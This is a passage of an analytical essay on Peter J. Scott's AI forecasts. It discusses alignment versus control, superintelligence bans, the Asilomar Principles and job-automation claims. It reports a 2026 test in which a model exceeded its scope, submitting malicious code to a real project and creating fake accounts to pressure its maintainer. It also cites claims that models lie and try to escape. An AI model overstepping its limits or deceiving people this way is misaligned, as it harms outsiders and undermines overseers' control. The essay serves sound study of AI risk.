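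The most direct test of the part of premise 3 about control was accidental. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no sign of real-world harm.

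One innocent explanation is that the model thought everyone it met was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays of the test, the model often reasoned this way, but for unsound reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

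Nobody chose this harm, so it was not misuse. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. People could still end the tests, so it was not loss of control as defined here. But it was more than a configuration error, because the model pursued an assigned goal by means its testers had not sanctioned, a small-scale example of Brundage's genie. The incident supports Bostrom's claim that a capable system may do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, though it is not evidence that the model had lasting aims of its own.

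In December AISI reported a result that concerns only what models are able to do. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The speed of progress caught the institute off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

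The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models were also following human instructions, so the result bears more directly on premise 2 than on premise 3. A criminal with such a model and no safeguards would be the "someone" in Scott's VOA interview. An AI that took over infrastructure by itself would need the same skill and a reason to use it. Neither case would establish premise 4, since companies and even countries can recover from an attack on their networks.

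Anthropic argued in August that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. If limited ability is the main protection, the faster progress that METR measured a few weeks later is weakening it, and alignment and safeguards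 will have to improve quickly enough to replace it.

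## The hoped-for future and what it requires

Scott hopes for a partnership between people and an ethical superintelligence. He told VOA that professions which "repair wounds in the human heart" might work with such an AI to develop medicines faster and cure cancer, other diseases and ageing. The AI might even "have something to teach us in psychology, in philosophy, ethics as well". People would share the planet with "a new species of silicon beings" many times more intelligent than themselves.

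This future requires the AI to be ethical and people to change through what Scott calls a "new renaissance of the study of the human heart". He thinks that with enough attention and funding, the next revolution will be in human consciousness.

The second condition is Scott's answer to both dangers. People whose wounds had healed would be less likely to make a killer virus, and he expects them to build safer machines. An ethical AI might also protect people from misuse. In his talk description on SpeakerHub, Scott asks whether AI could become so compassionate "that it can save us from ourselves", but he does not explain how. Such an AI could refuse to help a would-be killer, but the killer might use a different AI. To stop every garage virus, it would have to watch every garage and have the power to step in, which is close to the preventive policing Bostrom proposed.

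### Medicine so far

Scott's favourite medical example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Grammens in 2022 that scientists had worked out about 190,000 protein structures at great expense, and that AlphaFold then supplied the rest of some 200 million almost overnight and almost for free. He expected a thousandfold increase in knowledge to create new industries, some in medicine.

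Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists look for a drug that fits it, but they must still find one and show that it is safe and effective. By 2026 the AI-designed coronavirus vaccine from Cambridge had passed only an early trial in healthy volunteers. AI has sped up the first stages of medical research, but the cures Scott hopes for have yet to arrive. A superintelligence might design treatments in minutes, but some tests would still take years, and it could take decades to prove that a treatment for ageing adds decades to people's lives.

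### A partner nobody controls

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, distinguishes alignment from control in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview. Parents are aligned with their children, in that they try hard to keep them safe, but the children do not control them. An employee may be under the boss's control without being aligned, following orders while disagreeing about everything.

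The partner Scott hopes for is much more like the parent. So even his utopia would involve the loss of control that his book warns about, though people would be glad of the result.

Aguirre doubts that people could control a superintelligence as a boss controls an employee. He imagines a worker who thinks and acts a thousand times faster than the boss. If the boss took an hour to answer a question, the wait would feel like six weeks to the worker. Even a willing worker would start making most of the decisions alone. He compares such control to "a fern controlling General Motors" and concludes that people will probably need alignment to survive.

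Scott's word "ethical" leaves open whose values the AI should follow, and people trying to align it have to decide. Aguirre mentions mathematical results showing that no method of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable requirement. For example, suppose three well-meaning people rank three policies. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the AI picks, a majority would rather have another.

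Scott's hope that AI will teach people ethics adds another difficulty. Both a wiser AI and a badly aligned one might reach moral conclusions that most people found wrong. People would need some way to tell the two apart while they could still overrule the AI.

### Yampolskiy's case against building it

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody can make a superintelligence safe. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he argued that a safe one would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a serious mistake, no matter how much it improved itself or who tried to hack or corrupt it. He says complex software doesn't behave that way, and something smarter than all of humanity certainly won't.

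Scott doesn't think testing can solve the problem. The makers of a flight-scheduling tool can check for predictable errors, such as a departure after the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody can list in advance the errors to check for in a system that invents new physics.

Small risks do add up. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of getting through a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand years. But these figures assume the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. An aligned superintelligence might lower its risk like this by finding and repairing its own faults. Many mistakes would also not be fatal.

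The name "perpetual safety machine" is an overstatement, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but nobody has established a similar law against safe AI. Yampolskiy says he has shown that various tools needed for control are impossible. Even if he is right that nobody can guarantee safety, how likely it is remains an open question. His argument is still a serious problem for Scott, who did not explain to VOA how an ethical AI would stay ethical once it began rewriting itself.

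Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He would instead have narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins, which scientists could use to cure diseases. Aguirre also favours narrow systems like AlphaFold for science. If they are right, people could have many of the medical benefits of Scott's utopia without the risk of creating a superintelligent partner. They would have to do without its teacher of philosophy and ethics, because that role is too broad for a narrow system.

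A ban would be hard to achieve. Yampolskiy says it is easy not to build something, but also that rivals would replace a company that stopped alone. He wants the United States and China to press all the leading companies to stop together.

### From better people to better machines

Scott's idea that programmers create software in their own image fits hand-written code better than it fits modern AI, which learns mostly from other people's writing. A kind team could still build a system that has learned only to sound kind. Aguirre says a hard part of alignment is making AI systems truly care about what people care about "rather than just acting as if they do".

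Good intentions also do not protect against Brundage's genie. Aguirre thought that if someone gave an AI access to their email and bank account and told it only to make money overnight, it would almost certainly do things they did not approve of. The people whose tests led to the 2026 break-ins at outside organisations were trying to measure danger.

Competition is another obstacle. A decent head of an AI company may build a system that seems too dangerous because they fear a less careful rival will build it first. Better character would have to spread through all the leading companies before any of them could safely rely on it.

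However, Scott's concern with integrity is most convincing when a company has to act on a warning. Yampolskiy complains that every safety report shows a model lying, cheating and trying to escape, "and then we release it anyway". He exaggerates the findings, but engineering alone cannot make a company delay a profitable product.

### What the Asilomar Principles can do

The reporter who interviewed Scott for VOA pointed to two attempts at rules for AI. One was the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented in the 1940s to govern his fictional robots. The other was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, 23 statements that AI experts agreed on in January 2017, a month before Scott's book appeared. Unlike Asimov's laws, which are rules for the machines, most of the Asilomar Principles are about how people should build and use them.

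Several of the Asilomar AI Principles address Scott's fears directly. Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under principle 10, designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous AI match human values, and under principle 16, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves itself.

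The principles do not explain how to do any of this. Principle 10 sets a requirement that no one yet knows how to ensure is met. Principle 22 now applies to a real case, since AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not define "strict", and the list contains no penalty for a company that ignores it.

Such rules can still give employees, journalists and politicians a standard to hold companies to. The principles at least reached the California legislature, where a resolution from the 2023–24 session recites them (LegiScan, *CA ACR96*). However, a resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and does not bind AI companies.

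Principle 23 allows superintelligence if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all humanity. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute itself went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Yampolskiy's ban, by contrast, would be permanent.

### Whether people can change in time

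Yampolskiy's view of human nature also counts against Scott's hope. He says people have tried morals, ethics and lie detectors but "could never create a safe human". Societies have coped because people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person. A superintelligence would end that equality. The garage virus would also weaken it, because one person could kill millions before anyone intervened.

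This helps explain why Scott thinks hearts must change now, even though societies have survived for so long without such a change. It also shows how large the change would have to be. Halving the number of would-be killers would barely reduce the danger once a hundred million people had the means, and those who want to kill are probably among the least likely to seek help.

Scott's best reply is that averting the second danger requires far fewer people to change. Only a small number of companies build the most advanced AI, and their employees' attitudes can shift quickly. Even Yampolskiy sees hopeful signs in some company leaders' willingness to consider a pause, and in a 2026 letter in which perhaps 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help them slow down. Neither required a revolution in consciousness, but the employees' request for government help suggests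 that they did not think their own good intentions would be enough.

Technology might also spread psychological help faster than human therapists can. In 2022 Scott told Grammens that people could already talk to an AI therapist at three in the morning. According to his profile on Qwoted, a service that connects experts with journalists, he has created a programme to train coaches to make their clients resilient to disruption. Resilience is valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make people more ethical. Scott also can't rely on the superintelligence to change people, since they need to change before it arrives.

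Others share Scott's priorities but not his forecast. *The Essays*, by Zimmer, Wallach and colleagues, includes several pleas for human growth. Michael Zimmer argues that strengthening people's cognitive, social and ethical capacities matters more than accelerating AI. But he expects people to live alongside "powerful but limited tools", so they would have much longer to improve than they would with superintelligence.

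### Work, even if AI goes well

An AI able to cure ageing could probably do most jobs too, so people in Scott's hoped-for future might struggle to find work. He told VOA that people would need a new basis for employment, and that it was "very hard to see what that might be" once machines could think as well as humans. People found new kinds of work in earlier revolutions, but he thought there was little room left at the top of the hierarchy.

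Scott expected AI to replace chief executive, technology and finance officers before therapists and psychologists, whose work depends on understanding people well. His publicity, in Spreaker's *Peter J Scott*, contained the stronger claim that "nearly half of all job functions will be automated with virtually no alternatives" within the next few years.

A footnote cites *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), an Oxford study of American jobs, as the source of that figure. Working with AI researchers, Frey and Osborne judged 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements, using nine measures of what a job requires, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and employed 47% of American workers.

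The 47% was the share of workers in jobs that computers might become able to do, "perhaps a decade or two" later. *The Future of Employment* explicitly did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Scott's publicity changed "could" to "will", shortened the timetable and added the claim that workers would have virtually no alternatives.

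The study also gives little support to his claim about executives. Chief executives had a 1.5% probability of automation, and marriage and family therapists had 1.4%. Frey and Osborne had put both among the jobs they judged impossible to automate, so the gap between them is not meaningful. Some other therapists scored lower, but all these jobs were among the safest tenth. Scott's example of the AI therapist suggests that machines may take over some therapy quite early. Executives approve contracts and answer to a board, and a company may want a person to do that even if an AI gives better advice.

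Scott's instinct about programming was more accurate than the study he cited. Frey and Osborne thought well-paid, highly educated workers were the safest from automation, and gave developers of software applications only a 4.2% chance of being automated. Scott counted programming among the exposed jobs, and AI now does a great deal of it, though this doesn't mean it replaces every programmer.

*Behind the headline number*, a later review, tested Frey and Osborne's predictions against changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. The predictions did no better than the standard method of asking how routine a job is. The review also criticised the subjective way Frey and Osborne had decided which jobs were fully automatable.

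The 2026 job figures show no collapse. Forty-seven per cent of the jobs in the study is about 65 million, and losing that many with no alternatives would be unmistakable. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Even this loss may have had little to do with automation, since CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to interest rates and inflation.

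Unemployment fell to only 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that it fell because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Some may have given up after losing work to AI, but others will have retired or left for different reasons, and the totals don't separate them. Investment in AI was also helping manufacturers hire. The totals don't show whether executives are losing their jobs before therapists, and the second decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast won't end for years.

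Yampolskiy is less worried than Scott about a world without jobs. He considers it one of the best possible outcomes because people would still be alive. He accepts that some might lose their sense of purpose, but points out that retired people find plenty to do, and he expects virtual worlds to offer much more. But retired people usually have pensions or savings, and a society without jobs would have to find everyone another income. The Asilomar Principles call for broad sharing of the wealth AI creates, though they do not specify who should pay.
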